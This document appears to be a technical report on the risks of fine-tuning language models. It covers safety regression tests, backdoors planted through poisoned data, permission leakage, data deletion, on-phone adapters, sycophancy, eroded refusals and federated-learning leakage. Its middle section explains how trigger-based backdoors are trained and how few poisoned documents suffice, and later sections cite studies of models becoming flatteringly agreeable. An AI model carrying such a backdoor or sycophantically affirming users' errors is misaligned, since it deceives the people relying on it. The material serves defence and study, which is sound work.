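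While changing the model's values, the developers ran a narrower test of how often it refused unsafe requests, and they reported a loss of only 0.8 per cent. They don't say clearly which of two model sizes this figure describes, and the large suite covers much more than refusals, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, a company that relied on the refusal test alone could have released Snowdon with some confidence. Snowdon also passed every case in the category for answering safe requests. A model that refuses too little will do well there, so a company needs to test both whether a model answers safe requests and whether it refuses unsafe ones.

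Test results are only useful if someone has decided beforehand what counts as failing. A simple rule sets two limits for each category:

pass rate after ≥ F, and pass rate before − pass rate after ≤ D

Suppose, for illustration, that the lowest acceptable score (F) is 85 per cent and the largest acceptable fall (D) is 3 points. Thomson scores at least 85 per cent in all seven categories, but its score fell by more than 3 points in four of them: reliable information, jailbreaks, harmful content and political fairness (from 94.0 to 90.7). Without a limit on the fall, a very safe model could lose much of its safety and still pass.

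Small categories need some allowance for chance. If each category has n cases, and p₁ and p₂ are the pass rates before and after, the standard error of the difference is roughly

√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

For harmful content that comes to 0.7 points, so the fall of 3.1 points is very unlikely to be chance. For political fairness, with 450 cases, it comes to 1.8 points, so the fall of 3.3 points could be chance. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because many cases are variants of the same request and tend to pass or fail together.

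The company also has to test the model as employees will use it. Thomson's overall pass rate rose from 90.2 to 93.4 per cent with its reasoning step switched on, while the rate for DeepSeek-V4 Pro, another model in the comparison, fell from 88.9 to 81.1 per cent. Other settings also differed, so reasoning may not explain the whole change. The company has reason to run the test suite again whenever it merges an adapter, compresses the weights or connects the model to new tools.

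Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their suite contains no attacks that adapt to the model's answers and that nobody checked the automatic grades against human judgement. GLM-5.2 also wrote roughly two thirds of the basic requests, so its blind spots could affect both the requests and the grading. A hospital or bank using such a suite would have to add cases from its own work, such as a request for another patient's test results.

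### Tampered models, adapters and data

In-house training usually starts with files that somebody else made. Some inherited problems come from the developer's choices. Thomson Reuters changed the values of Qwen3.5-397B because it scored 51.5 per cent on the company's test of political neutrality. The finished model, Thomson, scored 97.3 per cent. Other problems come from tampering, which is harder to find because the person responsible is trying to hide it.

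To plant a backdoor, an attacker combines ordinary examples with a smaller number that contain the trigger, such as an odd phrase, and the answer the attacker wants. Training then lowers

loss = −Σ log p(normal answer | ordinary request) − Σ log p(attacker's answer | request with trigger)

The model can fit both the ordinary and the poisoned examples because the trigger reliably shows which kind of answer will follow. A model that checks invoices could learn to approve any that contain a trigger phrase, while its accuracy on ordinary invoices would look normal. An attacker can put a backdoor into a complete model or a small adapter, or publish the poisoned examples as a dataset and leave the victim to do the training.

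An attacker may need only a small number of poisoned examples. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute pretrained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, where success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and much less on their share of the data. The pretraining backdoor only made the models write gibberish, so a more elaborate one might take more than 250 documents. Still, the results suggest that a large dataset can't be relied on to dilute poison until it is harmless. A large dataset also makes poison harder to notice. An employee might spot 250 strange messages among the support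 company's 5,000, where they would be one in 20, but would be less likely to spot them among 500,000, where they would be one in 2,000.

The risk also depends on who writes the data. Customers write the support company's messages, so an outsider can easily get a trigger phrase into its dataset. But in supervised fine-tuning, the company's employees write the answers, and the attacker would also have to influence those. Continued pretraining on raw text offers no such protection, because the model learns to predict everything in the documents.

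A model file can pass a malware scan and still contain a backdoor. Malware scanners look for program code, which some older file formats allow and which runs as soon as someone loads the model. Newer formats such as safetensors avoid this problem by storing only numbers and simple descriptions, but a backdoor consists of ordinary numbers, so these files can contain one too.

A publisher can also add a digital signature by signing the file's hash with a private key. Anyone can then check that the file comes from the holder of that key and that nobody has altered it since. This check would reveal that a criminal had replaced a well-known model on a download site, but not that the publisher had planted a backdoor before signing or had unknowingly trained on a poisoned dataset.

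Behavioural tests rarely find a trigger by luck. If the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10¹² possibilities, and trying 11,167 of them at random would give about a one in 90 million chance of finding it. Li and colleagues found that training a model on refusals does not reliably repair it either.

The more dependable precautions limit what a company downloads and allow it to undo mistakes. The company can restrict downloads to a few publishers and record the hash of every base model, adapter and dataset used in a training run. If someone later finds a fault in a public dataset, the company can use that record to find which models to withdraw. If it keeps each adapter separate from the base model, it can detach a suspect adapter in seconds. When a model approves payments, ordinary software should still check the amount and the recipient, so that a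 hidden phrase can't release the money by itself.

### Leakage between colleagues

Fine-tuning a model on restricted documents can expose their contents to employees who aren't allowed to read them. Suppose a company trains one model on documents from several departments, including a salary list that only payroll may read. The file server would stop a support worker from opening the list, but the worker can ask the model what a colleague earns. Its answers come from the same weights for every user, so the list's access restrictions don't apply. The model may give the right salary, invent one or refuse, depending partly on how often the figure appeared in training. Telling the model to keep salaries confidential makes disclosure less likely but leaves the figures in the weights.

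The company has several alternatives:

| Arrangement | What a support worker can reach | After a payroll employee moves to support |
|---|---|---|
| One model trained on all three documents | All three | The employee can still reach the salary list |
| One model trained on the holiday policy | The holiday policy | Nothing needs to change |
| One adapter per department | The refund guide and the holiday policy | The company switches the employee to the other adapter |
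| Search that checks permissions | The refund guide and the holiday policy | The search stops returning the salary list |

The simplest safe rule is to let people use a model only if they are entitled to see all of its training data. If the training set included all three documents, nobody in either department would qualify. A company that follows this rule will therefore tend to train many small models, or to train only on documents that most employees may read.

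#### Microsoft's Copilot Tuning

Microsoft built a version of this rule into Copilot Tuning, a service that let large organisations tune models on their own documents without writing code. The service runs on Microsoft's machines, but permissions pose the same problem in-house. The organisation chooses which groups of employees may use a model, and according to Microsoft, the service leaves out of training any file that those groups can't open. In the example, a model meant for both departments would learn only from the holiday policy.

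The protection weakens as permissions change. The service trains on a copy of the files and records who may read them at that moment. Microsoft warns in its guide for administrators that the copy doesn't update when the originals do, and that the originals' retention and data-loss rules don't apply to it. The agent's owner can also change who may use the agent at any time. Microsoft promises elsewhere that tuned agents return only information a user is authorised to see, but it also advises customers to "treat each model as a copy of the trained data". Following that advice is safer, because an employee who loses access to a file may still have access to a model trained on it. The administrators' guide contradicts itself on whether switching off tuning stops existing agents, so anyone dealing with a leak should block or delete the agent itself.

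New customers can't currently rely on the service. itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, an IT company's copy of a Microsoft notice, says that tuning would stop by 20 August 2026 and that Microsoft would discard unfinished runs. Agents already tuned keep working. Microsoft scheduled a preview of a new version for September and the start of its general release for December.

#### An adapter for each group

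Separate adapters let one base model serve people with different access rights. *SEQR* (2025) describes an early system of this kind, AdapterSwap, which trains a separate LoRA adapter on each section of the data so that the organisation can decide which adapters each user's requests may load. In the example, the company trains a payroll adapter, a support adapter and a shared one. Ordinary access-control software identifies the user before the model runs and loads only the adapters that user is allowed to use.

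The number of adapters can grow quickly. With g groups of employees, documents can have up to

2^g − 1

different access lists, which is 3 for two departments and 1,023 for ten. Few companies would use them all, but some adapters would have very little data to learn from. *PermDoRA* (2026) trains one adapter per subject area and allows three operations. The system can load a single adapter, merge a permitted selection into one, or average all the adapters that a person's role allows. Its wider subject is how adapters interfere with one another, which matters here because a payroll manager who is entitled to three adapters may get worse answers from the combination than from each one alone.

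Some systems also choose the adapter automatically. *SEQR* formalises methods that pick the adapter with the strongest response to the request, measured by the length of the change it makes. For an input x and the two matrices of adapter i, that means choosing the i that gives the largest

‖xBᵢAᵢ‖

A question about wages would presumably trigger the strongest response from the payroll adapter, no matter who asks. The permission check therefore has to come first, so that the program chooses only among adapters the person may use.

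LOCKET, the system in *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026), adds a middle level of access. It trains some adapters on the original data and others on a protected version, such as one with personal details masked. A payroll clerk could use an adapter trained on real salaries, while an analyst studying pay scales could use one trained on masked records. Training the adapters together is faster, but the designers prefer to train them independently, which keeps them isolated and makes them easier to audit.

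#### Measuring whether the separation works

Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues gave this field its name and its main measure in *Permissioned LLMs* (2025). They call the measure access advantage, and it compares how a model performs on material the user may see and on material the user may not. One version uses scores on ordinary tasks:

utility gap = score on permitted material − score on forbidden material

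The other uses a membership test to see whether the two kinds of material can be told apart. The researchers report that their adapter-based methods kept subjects apart on five public datasets, which included news articles and medical questions. Public subjects are an imperfect substitute for company secrets, because the base model's training data may already have included some material on all of them.

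A large gap can also hide a leak. Suppose the payroll adapter answers 90 per cent of salary questions correctly and the support adapter 30 per cent, which gives a gap of 60 points. If a model that has never seen the salary list gets 5 per cent by guessing, the support adapter has still revealed a lot. A company should therefore compare a user without permission against a model that never trained on the file:

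leak = forbidden score − score of a model trained without the file

Another approach is to train one model to answer or refuse depending on who is asking. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) assigned user roles to questions that require a database query. It used LoRA to train Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to write the query if the role allowed it and otherwise to reply "Access Denied". About half the examples called for each response. *Permit* (2026) instead changes a model's internal representations according to the user's permissions.

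Both methods are a weak basis for access control because they depend on the model behaving correctly, and further training easily removes refusals. In the database experiment, the database can check the user's rights again before it runs the query. There is no such second check when the salary is in the weights, so separate adapters are the better choice for facts that some employees must never see.

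#### Retrieval at each request

The company can also leave confidential facts out of training and look them up when someone asks:

1. The system identifies the employee from their login.
2. It searches only the documents that the employee may open at that moment.
3. It adds the relevant passages to the request.

When someone changes departments, their next search uses their new access rights, with no retraining. The method depends on accurate permissions. If a manager has made the salary list readable by everyone by mistake, the search can show it to employees who might not otherwise have found it. The system must also keep retrieved passages out of logs and saved answers that other employees can read.

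Retrieval can't always replace training. C3 AI, a software company, defines data types in its own way, which doesn't appear in public training data. According to Lorica, a model with retrieval alone passed 11 per cent of the company's internal coding tests. Adding agents and tools raised frontier models to around 60 per cent, but each response took about two minutes. C3 AI published these figures and sells fine-tuned models, so it has reason to stress the gap. Still, the example shows the kind of knowledge that is hard to supply through retrieved excerpts.

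Most companies can train a model only on style, terminology and procedures that everyone using it may read, and retrieve salaries, client names and medical details at each request. The company in the example can train on the holiday policy, and perhaps on a version of the refund guide without customer details, and keep the salary list on the file server.

### Deleting one record

To remove one record from a tuned model, the company has to replace the model. If D is the training data, r the record and M the training procedure, the company has M(D) and needs a model that it could have got from

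M(D without r)

The only certain way to remove a record's influence from a model is to go back to a version from before it saw the record and train again on the remaining data. Microsoft tells Copilot Tuning customers that they must retrain a model if someone in its training data makes a valid deletion request under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Customers can instead delete the agent, which removes both the tuned model and the copy of the files.

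This is easy for a small adapter. The support company can retrain on 4,999 messages for about $3.30, check the new adapter and delete the old one. For Thomson Reuters, repeating its full final run would take up to $450,000 and three weeks of computing, so a company with a model that size would want to collect requests and handle many of them in one retraining.

Dividing the data among several adapters reduces the work, because the company has to retrain only the ones that contain a deleted record. With k adapters of equal size and m deletion requests spread at random, the expected number to retrain is

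k × [1 − (1 − 1/k)^m]

With 20 adapters and one deletion request, the company retrains one adapter, on 5 per cent of the data. With ten requests, it can expect to retrain about eight, on 40 per cent of the data. Waiting to collect requests therefore reduces the saving and leaves people's data in the model for longer.

Finding every copy of a record can take more effort than the training. The record may also be in saved checkpoints, merged models, backups and the test set. Chen and colleagues rephrased documents before training on them, and a company that does the same has to trace the rephrased versions too. Thomson's developers expect to build new generations on the checkpoints of earlier ones. If a company does this and has trained three generations since adding the record to the first, removing the record's influence means going back to the model from before the first generation and repeating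 all the training since.

Faster methods are meant to remove a record from a finished model without retraining it, but they may only suppress the record, so a company that uses them can't promise that the data is gone. The company can avoid much of this problem by keeping an untouched copy of the base model and a list of which records went into each run. Facts that people are likely to ask the company to delete, such as a customer's address, are better kept in a database, where deleting them takes one command.

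## What changes when a model learns on a person's own phone?

Training a model on a phone can keep the owner's raw data away from any company. But the resulting adapter contains information about the owner, and nobody without access to the phone can see how the model's behaviour has changed. Few people face these risks yet, because training a language model's weights on a phone is still largely research. Commercial assistants mostly personalise their answers by storing notes about the user and adding them to the prompt.

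### What is on the market

| Arrangement | Who trains the weights | Where the owner's data goes | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for every phone | Apple or Google | Into the prompt, for one request | On the market |
| Weights tuned for one app | The app's developer, before release | Into the prompt, for one request | Apple has ended its adapter programme; apps can supply their own models |
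| Stored memories | Nobody | Into saved notes, which the app adds to later prompts | The usual form of personalisation |
| Personal adapter | The phone | Into the adapter's weights | Research and developers' tools |

Apple's adapter programme was for app developers, and its adapters didn't learn from the person using the phone. According to Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*, developers trained a LoRA adapter for the iPhone's built-in language model on a Mac with at least 32 GB of memory or a Linux machine with GPUs. Apple suggested 100 to 1,000 examples for a basic task and at least 5,000 for a complex one. Each adapter took up about 160 MB, and phones downloaded it from the developer's server. Developers needed Apple's permission to deploy adapters, but not to train or test them. They had to train a new adapter for each version of the system model.

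A reply in the Apple developer forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit* confirms that Apple stopped supporting adapters with version 27 of its operating systems. In another thread, *Download link broken for Foundation Models Adaptor Training Toolkit*, an Apple engineer directs developers to Core AI, a framework for running their own models on Apple devices. Since June 2026, apps have also been able to use other companies' models through the same programming interface as Apple's, according to Apple's *Foundation Models updates*.

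A developer can therefore still put fine-tuned weights on an iPhone, but has to supply a whole model. At 4.5 bits per weight, a model with 3 billion weights takes about 1.7 GB, more than ten times the size of one of the old adapters. Apple's safety guardrails apply to its own system model, so a developer who uses another model probably has to add a filter. Developers who stay with the system model can change its instructions and tools during a conversation. They should retest their prompts whenever Apple updates the model, which is much less work than retraining an adapter. Apple's *What's new in AI & machine learning* recommends MLX on Macs for training.

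Android's built-in model, Gemini Nano, runs inside a system service called AICore. Google trains a small adapter for each of several tasks, such as summarising and proofreading (Android Developers Blog, 2025). Google's *Gemini Nano* lists prompts, chat history, tools and search by meaning as the options for app developers. A developer who wants different weights can supply another model. Google's *Deploy a fine tuned Gemma 270m model* shows how to put a small tuned model into an Android app, and O'Reilly, a software developer, did this with a larger Gemma model that analyses golf swings. In both cases, the model is trained before it reaches the phone.

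Stored memories are much more common than training on the phone. *When Personalization Misleads* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes memory features in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude that automatically extract a user's traits and history for use in later conversations. Tether's *Fabric Research* describes a tool that trains LoRA adapters on phone GPUs, but this is the company's account of its own product.

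### A three-month trial with 28 students

*MobileFineTuner*, a paper by Geng, Zhao and colleagues for a conference in May 2027, describes a three-month trial of on-phone training with 28 students. Each student wore a Huawei watch that recorded steps, calories, walking distance, heart rate and sleep. An app on the student's phone turned these records into 8,000 question-and-answer pairs by filling in templates that GPT-5.5 had written without seeing any personal data. For a student who averaged 11,154 steps a day, for example, the app could pair "Have I been moving enough recently?" with a yes and a recommendation to keep a steady pace. At night, the phone used the pairs to train an adapter for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights.

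GPT-5.5 graded the answers from 0 to 5 and gave the tuned models higher average scores than the untuned one in all five question categories. The gains were clearest for adjusting goals and recommending plans, although the researchers show the scores only in charts. In another test, on 1,600 questions from one student, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the tuned model better in four of the five categories. Fine-tuning also scored higher overall than giving the untuned model extra instructions or two retrieved examples, and combining fine-tuning with retrieved examples worked best.

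These scores probably overstate the benefit to the students. The app used rules to choose the reference answers, and Claude awarded two of its five points for agreement with them. A tuned model could therefore gain points by learning the app's standard advice, whether or not that advice was good. The researchers used different dates and templates for training and testing, which reduces but doesn't remove this problem. The grades also don't show whether the students found the answers more useful, slept better or walked more.

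The training was slow, but a fast phone could do it overnight. In a separate speed test with the same model, a recent iQOO phone took about 15 seconds per update on eight short texts, and an older Huawei took 55 seconds. At those speeds, one pass through 8,000 examples would take about 4 hours on the iQOO and 15 on the Huawei, and longer examples would take longer. Nightly training on only the new records would be much quicker. Continuous training of another small model heated the Huawei so much that charging took 4 hours. Pausing between updates while the battery was low cut the charging time to 3 hours.

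The students' raw records stayed on their phones, but information derived from them did not. The students had given informed consent, and Geng and colleagues published all 224,000 question-and-answer pairs as an anonymised dataset. An app can truthfully promise to train on the phone and keep raw data there while still sending out averages, answers or the adapter itself.

### What an adapter reveals about its owner

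An adapter can reveal what its training data was about even if nobody can recover a sentence of it. In *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, Rane (2026) trained 36 adapters on 18 public datasets covering medicine, code, mathematics, languages other than English, and stories. A classifier then predicted the subject of each adapter's training data from the tuned model's replies to neutral prompts such as "Describe your morning routine." It was right 64 per cent of the time on datasets it wasn't trained on, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

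The classifier was even more accurate on familiar datasets, matching adapters trained on different samples from the same dataset at least 98 per cent of the time, though some samples overlapped. If one person's writing leaves a similar trace, someone with a few of that person's messages could train a comparison adapter and use it to identify an unlabelled adapter as that person's. This remains a possibility, because Rane tested public datasets, not individuals.

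Someone could copy an adapter from an unlocked phone, a backup or an app that can read the file, and deleting the original wouldn't affect the copy. An attacker with the adapter and an open-weight base model has everything needed for membership inference. The owner also can't rely on LoRA to prevent extraction of training text. It resisted extraction in experiments by Marek and colleagues, but Noor and colleagues extracted frequently repeated secrets from LoRA models.

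Requiring a key to use the adapter may not help against copying. In *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing*, users need a key to reach the unprotected adapter, but the security tests assume an attacker who can only send questions and read replies. A thief with the adapter file has more access than that. Encrypting the file protects it on a lost phone or in a stolen backup, provided the thief doesn't also get the decryption key, but it doesn't protect the adapter from the app that decrypts and uses it.

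### Messages from other people

A phone's owner can agree to train a model on their own messages, but about half of a typical conversation comes from somebody else. A friend who confides a diagnosis hasn't agreed to have it stored in the owner's adapter. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment with GPT-J-6B, an older open-weight model whose training data included the Enron emails. When given 5,000 prompts containing only a blank email header, the model produced an average of 374 different email addresses from that data. The model learned these addresses in its original training, and a personal adapter is trained on much less text, but the experiment shows how correspondents' details can come out without anyone asking for them.

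The app could ask for permission separately for each source, such as notes, sent emails and group chats. It could also train the model to write only the owner's replies. The model would still read the friend's message but wouldn't directly learn to write it. The model tuned on German hospital records rarely completed names that it had only read, which offers some support for this training method. The method fails when the owner repeats the information, for instance by replying "I'm so sorry about the cancer." None of these experiments tested consent by source, and the owner's permission still wouldn't mean that the friend had agreed.

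### Gradual loss of safety training

A phone that trains every night can weaken a model's safety training a little at a time. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026), a review of risks on phones and other local devices, warns that repeated local updates can gradually erode refusals. *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models* (2026) describes the same problem using a score S between 0 and 1 for how well a model follows a rule. Erosion has occurred when

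S(personalised model) < S(original model)

This loss can happen while the model keeps getting better at the owner's task, so the owner may see only the improvement. Privacy makes the loss harder to detect, because the developer can't read the model's answers on the phone.

There is no direct evidence of how training on a phone affects refusals. The campus results cover only answer quality, memory and energy. Earlier experiments suggest that a short LoRA run on ordinary data does limited damage, while heavy overtraining on ten everyday examples can remove most refusals. A phone that trains many times on one day's few messages could resemble the overtrained models, so the number of passes may matter more than the number of nights it trains.

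### Agreement with the owner's mistakes

Personalisation can also make a model agree with its owner's mistakes, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. If the owner believes that antibiotics cure colds and prefers answers that say so, training on those preferences could make the model repeat that mistake and perhaps accept others the owner makes. Most of the recent evidence, though, concerns personal information in the prompt rather than training.

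*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested both trained weights and prompts. The researchers counted agreement as inappropriate only if the user's claim needed correcting or qualifying. To test trained weights, they trained a 3-billion-weight Llama model by reinforcement learning, using another model as the grader. When the grader's instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher than when the instructions played those values down. The researchers had picked these values because they were likely to increase inappropriate agreement. Randomly chosen values increased it in some cases and reduced it in others.

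The researchers also compared the answers people preferred and rejected in three existing datasets. Preferred answers were only slightly more agreeable overall. The largest difference came when users of Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, made moral or personal claims that the researchers' grader judged invalid. The preferred answer to these claims was more agreeable than the rejected one much more often than the reverse, a gap of 23.4 points. In a dataset designed to represent people in five countries, the gap on such claims was slightly negative. A phone that learns from one owner's choices has no other people's preferences to balance them, so its training signal could be as one-sided as the owner's preferences.

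Prompts had a larger effect in the same study. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 people and asked several models for personal advice. Adding a memory profile increased overly agreeable answers by 45 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 per cent for GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change, so the problem isn't inevitable. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) tested nine models with user descriptions in the prompt and found that the role a model plays also matters.

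Sun and colleagues used small language models in place of human learners to study how learning from a personalised model affects people. The simulated learners' accuracy was 10.5 per cent lower on average when the model teaching them had access to the user's past conversations. Real people might check the answer or argue back, so the size of the effect on them is uncertain.

None of these experiments trained an adapter on one person's preferences and then measured how much it agreed with that person's errors. The figures of 2.95 and 6.97 points also come from different set-ups, so they don't show that trained weights are safer than prompts.

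### Controls on the phone

| Risk | Control | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Someone copies the adapter | Encrypt it and leave it out of backups | Encryption is standard for private files, but these studies didn't test it on personal adapters |
| An attacker detects training records | Switch off random parts of the adapter during training (dropout), or leave some layers untrained | Both reduced membership inference in *LoRA-Leak* while keeping the model useful |
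| Other people's messages enter the training data | Ask for consent by source and train only on the owner's words | Indirect evidence from hospital records |
| The model starts giving harmful answers | Run a fixed filter outside the adapter | Google uses one, but its descriptions give no detection rates |
| Refusals weaken or agreement grows | Test each new adapter before accepting it | Google tests its own adapters centrally; the campus trial didn't report such a test |
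| The owner wants to undo the training | Detach the adapter | Follows from how LoRA works |

A fixed filter is useful because it sits outside the model's weights and adapters, so personal training can't change it. AICore, for example, checks requests before they reach Gemini Nano and checks the answers afterwards. A similar filter could block weapons instructions from a model that had stopped refusing harmful requests, but it would be less likely to catch a polite answer that agrees with a false belief about antibiotics. An owner who trains a model with their own tools can also leave the filter out.

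Local tests could cover both problems. According to another post on the Android Developers Blog (2025), Google already tests each new version of Gemini Nano centrally, using human raters, other models and statistical measures, then decides whether a feature needs a new adapter. A phone could run a smaller automatic test and keep the previous adapter if the new one failed.

The test should compare each new adapter with the original model. If refusals fell by 0.2 percentage points every night, a comparison with the previous night's model would probably never raise an alarm, yet refusals could be 18 points lower after 90 nights. Suppose the phone tries 200 harmful requests and the original model refuses 95 per cent of them. The standard error of the difference is about

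√(2 × 0.95 × 0.05 / 200) = 2.2 percentage points

A fall of 2 points could then be chance, but a fall of 10 almost certainly wouldn't be. The test needn't take long, because the first few words of a reply usually show whether the model is refusing. At ten tokens per request, the phone would generate only 2,000 tokens for 200 requests.

Testing a phone's model for excessive agreement requires different questions. *OP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for assistants with stored memories, tests whether a model accepts false facts, confirms memories that don't exist and always takes the user's side in a dispute. A phone could put the same kinds of question to a personal adapter and send the developer only a pass or fail result. That would give outsiders some warning of a widespread problem without showing them anyone's messages.

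Sun and colleagues tested a more selective remedy for personalised prompts. A small classifier uses the model's activations to estimate whether personal history is distorting a factual answer. If so, the system removes that history's influence or reduces it. On average, this raised a combined score for factual and personal questions by more than half. With an adapter, a simpler version would answer factual questions from the base model alone, but this still needs testing.

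Resetting the model to its original weights is the most certain way to undo a bad change. This works only if the phone has saved an untouched copy of the base model or kept the adapter separate, so that detaching it leaves the base model unchanged. A reset affects only the model on that phone, so the owner also has to delete any backup copies of the adapter.

### Are stored memories enough?

Most personal facts are better stored as memories than trained into an adapter. If the owner's doctor changes, the app can replace one line and the next answer will use the new name. Reliably removing the old name from an adapter means training again without it, which would take about two hours for the 405-record history on the iPhone. The owner can also read a list of memories to see what information the assistant has about them, which they can't do by looking at the numbers in an adapter.

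Stored memories can also provide much of the benefit. *FinPerMA* (2026) measured how well models answered personal questions with no history, with the full history, and with relevant parts retrieved by search. Search recovered about 88 per cent of the improvement from the full history, and one search method used 1,400 tokens instead of 12,800. Summaries and profiles recovered 54 to 79 per cent, probably because they left out details. These figures compare ways of using text, so they don't show how well a trained adapter would have done.

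Adapters have a particular weakness with facts. In *User as Engram*, Li (2026) trained a separate adapter for each user and found that it could repeat the user's facts but was poor at reasoning with them. For example, it might give the name of a user's heart clinic when asked for it, but not use it when asked where to go for a check-up. On one small base model, the adapters also more than tripled the average prediction loss on unrelated text. That model was unusually fragile and was trained for 1,500 steps on each fact, and stronger models showed less damage. Li proposes storing each fact in its own entries in a special memory table inside the model, which would make facts easier to separate, but ordinary models don't have such a table.

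*PRIME* (2025), however, reports that training preferences into the weights generally worked better than storing them as text. Geng and colleagues found that fine-tuning beat retrieval on three of five public tests of reasoning and knowledge and lost on the other two. Training seems most useful for habits that are hard to write down, such as the film tagging in the iPhone study.

Storing memories instead of training the model doesn't remove the safety problems. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) reports that even harmless memories made assistants more likely to fulfil harmful requests in most categories. The effect was larger in systems that kept detailed memories than in those that kept abstract ones. An app could therefore store "prefers short answers" rather than the conversation that revealed it, although *FinPerMA* suggests that such summaries lose useful information.

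On present evidence, an assistant should begin with a short list of memories that its owner can edit. A personal adapter is worth adding only if it clearly improves a particular task and passes the same tests as the original model.

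## What leaks when many devices train one model together?

The updates that devices send during shared training can be used to reconstruct the text the devices trained on. In one 2026 experiment, a participant recovered, word for word, 100 of the 128 sentences that four others had trained on, without seeing anyone else's individual update. Adding random noise stopped that attack completely, and Google adds noise when it trains the models behind Gboard, its Android keyboard.

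Federated learning trains one shared model on data from many devices or organisations without pooling the raw data where the operator can read it. Unlike a personal adapter, which serves one phone's owner, the shared model goes back to every participant. Google researchers introduced the method in 2016, and hospitals and banks have since used it on medical records and fraud data.

### One round of training

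1. The operator picks a group of devices and sends them the current model.
2. Each device trains the model on its own data.
3. Each device sends back an update, which is the change that training made to the weights. With LoRA, the update covers only the adapter.
4. The operator averages the updates, applies the result to the shared model and starts another round.

If Δᵢ is the update from device i, a round with n devices gives

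new weights = old weights + (Δ₁ + … + Δₙ) / n

Google trained a Japanese model for Gboard in 3,000 such rounds over 38 days, with 6,500 phones in each round, as Daly, Xiao and colleagues report in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026).

### How a gradient reveals its input

A layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds a constant, called the bias. With two inputs, one of its outputs is

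h = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

Let g be the rate at which the loss changes as h changes. The gradients for w₁, w₂ and b are gx₁, gx₂ and g. If the inputs are 3 and 5 and g is 0.2, the device sends 0.6, 1.0 and 0.2. Anyone who sees these numbers can divide the first two by the third to recover 3 and 5. In a language model, the inputs to the early layers represent words, so recovering them can reveal the text.

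Mixing several examples gives some protection. If a second example has inputs 1 and 2 and a g of 0.1, the gradients add up to 0.7, 1.2 and 0.3. The same division now gives 2.33 and 4, which match neither example.

In *FEDSPY-LLM*, Meerza, Wang and Liu (2026) measured how well mixing examples in a batch protects them from an operator who follows the rules but studies one device's gradients. They scored the recovered text from 0 to 100 by how many words it shared with the original. For BERT, a small older language model, the score was 94.5 with one short sentence in the batch, 79.8 with eight and 23.8 with 128. Longer clinical notes were harder to recover, with a score of 50.9 for a batch of eight.

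LoRA also made recovery harder, because the device sends far fewer numbers. With four sentences in the batch, the score for a 7-billion-weight Llama model fell from 96.6 to 55.7 when a variant of LoRA was used. The score for pairs of neighbouring words fell further, from 93.1 to 36.3, which means much of the recovered text was out of order.

LoRA gives much less protection if the operator tampers with the model. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) assumes that the operator sends out a base model and adapter altered so that the gradients expose the training text. The attack recovered 16-token texts almost perfectly from most of the models tested. With 64 texts in a batch, it still recovered between 42 and 52 per cent of the tokens. A smaller adapter didn't prevent this, because the attacker could combine gradients from several layers. The altered model may perform badly, but users may not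 notice, because the attack needs only one round and phones usually train overnight.

### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation hides each device's update from the operator and reveals only the total. Suppose three phones have updates of 4, 7 and 1. They add secret masks of +10, −3 and −7, which sum to zero, and send 14, 4 and −6. The operator adds these up and gets 12, the correct total. Real masks are random and change every round, so the operator learns nothing from a masked update alone.

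This would block the attack by Meerza and colleagues, which needs one device's gradients. It doesn't stop a dishonest operator, who still chooses the model that each device receives. Sami and colleagues gave their target a different adapter from everyone else's, so that the useful information in the total came only from the target. They recovered every token of 16-token texts with either 25 or 100 users, and about 80 per cent of the tokens in 32-token texts.

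*From Efficiency to Leakage Privacy Backdoor in Federated Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes similar results on a larger scale with an attack called NeuroImprint. Ten participants each trained on 800 records with secure aggregation switched on. The attack recovered a reported 59 to 79 per cent of the target's records, although some results in the paper are as low as 53 per cent. The recovered text was nearly exact with a simple optimiser, but AdamW, a version of Adam, produced garbled text that often kept the meaning.

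NeuroImprint barely changed the model's accuracy, so participants would have little reason to suspect it. But it needs public data resembling the target's. When the two came from different datasets, recovery ranged from 25 to 74 per cent. The altered adapter also contains repeated rows of numbers, which the participants' software could look for. Publishing a hash of each round's model would let devices check that they had all received the same one, but an operator could send everyone the same altered adapter and recover records without knowing whose they were.

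The combined update can leak training data even when the operator is honest. In *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning*, Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026) tested an attack by an ordinary participant, who receives the shared model before and after each round. The difference between the two models gives the average update, and subtracting the participant's own share leaves the average of everyone else's. One experiment used 128 sentences, 32 from each of four other participants. The highest recovery rate was 80.2 per cent across all the settings with more tokens than earlier attacks could handle.

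This attack is most worrying for small groups, such as a few hospitals. Recovery fell to just over 40 per cent when the total included 512 short sentences, and it approached zero in the largest tests, which combined up to 65,536 tokens. If 6,500 phones contributed 100 tokens each, the total would be 650,000 tokens, about ten times as many.

The attack is also fully effective only on models with a particular internal layout, such as Pythia and GPT-J, and the study covers full fine-tuning rather than LoRA. Shrikanth and colleagues claim perfect precision, meaning every sentence they identify is correct, but precision was only 67 per cent on texts of up to 96 tokens.

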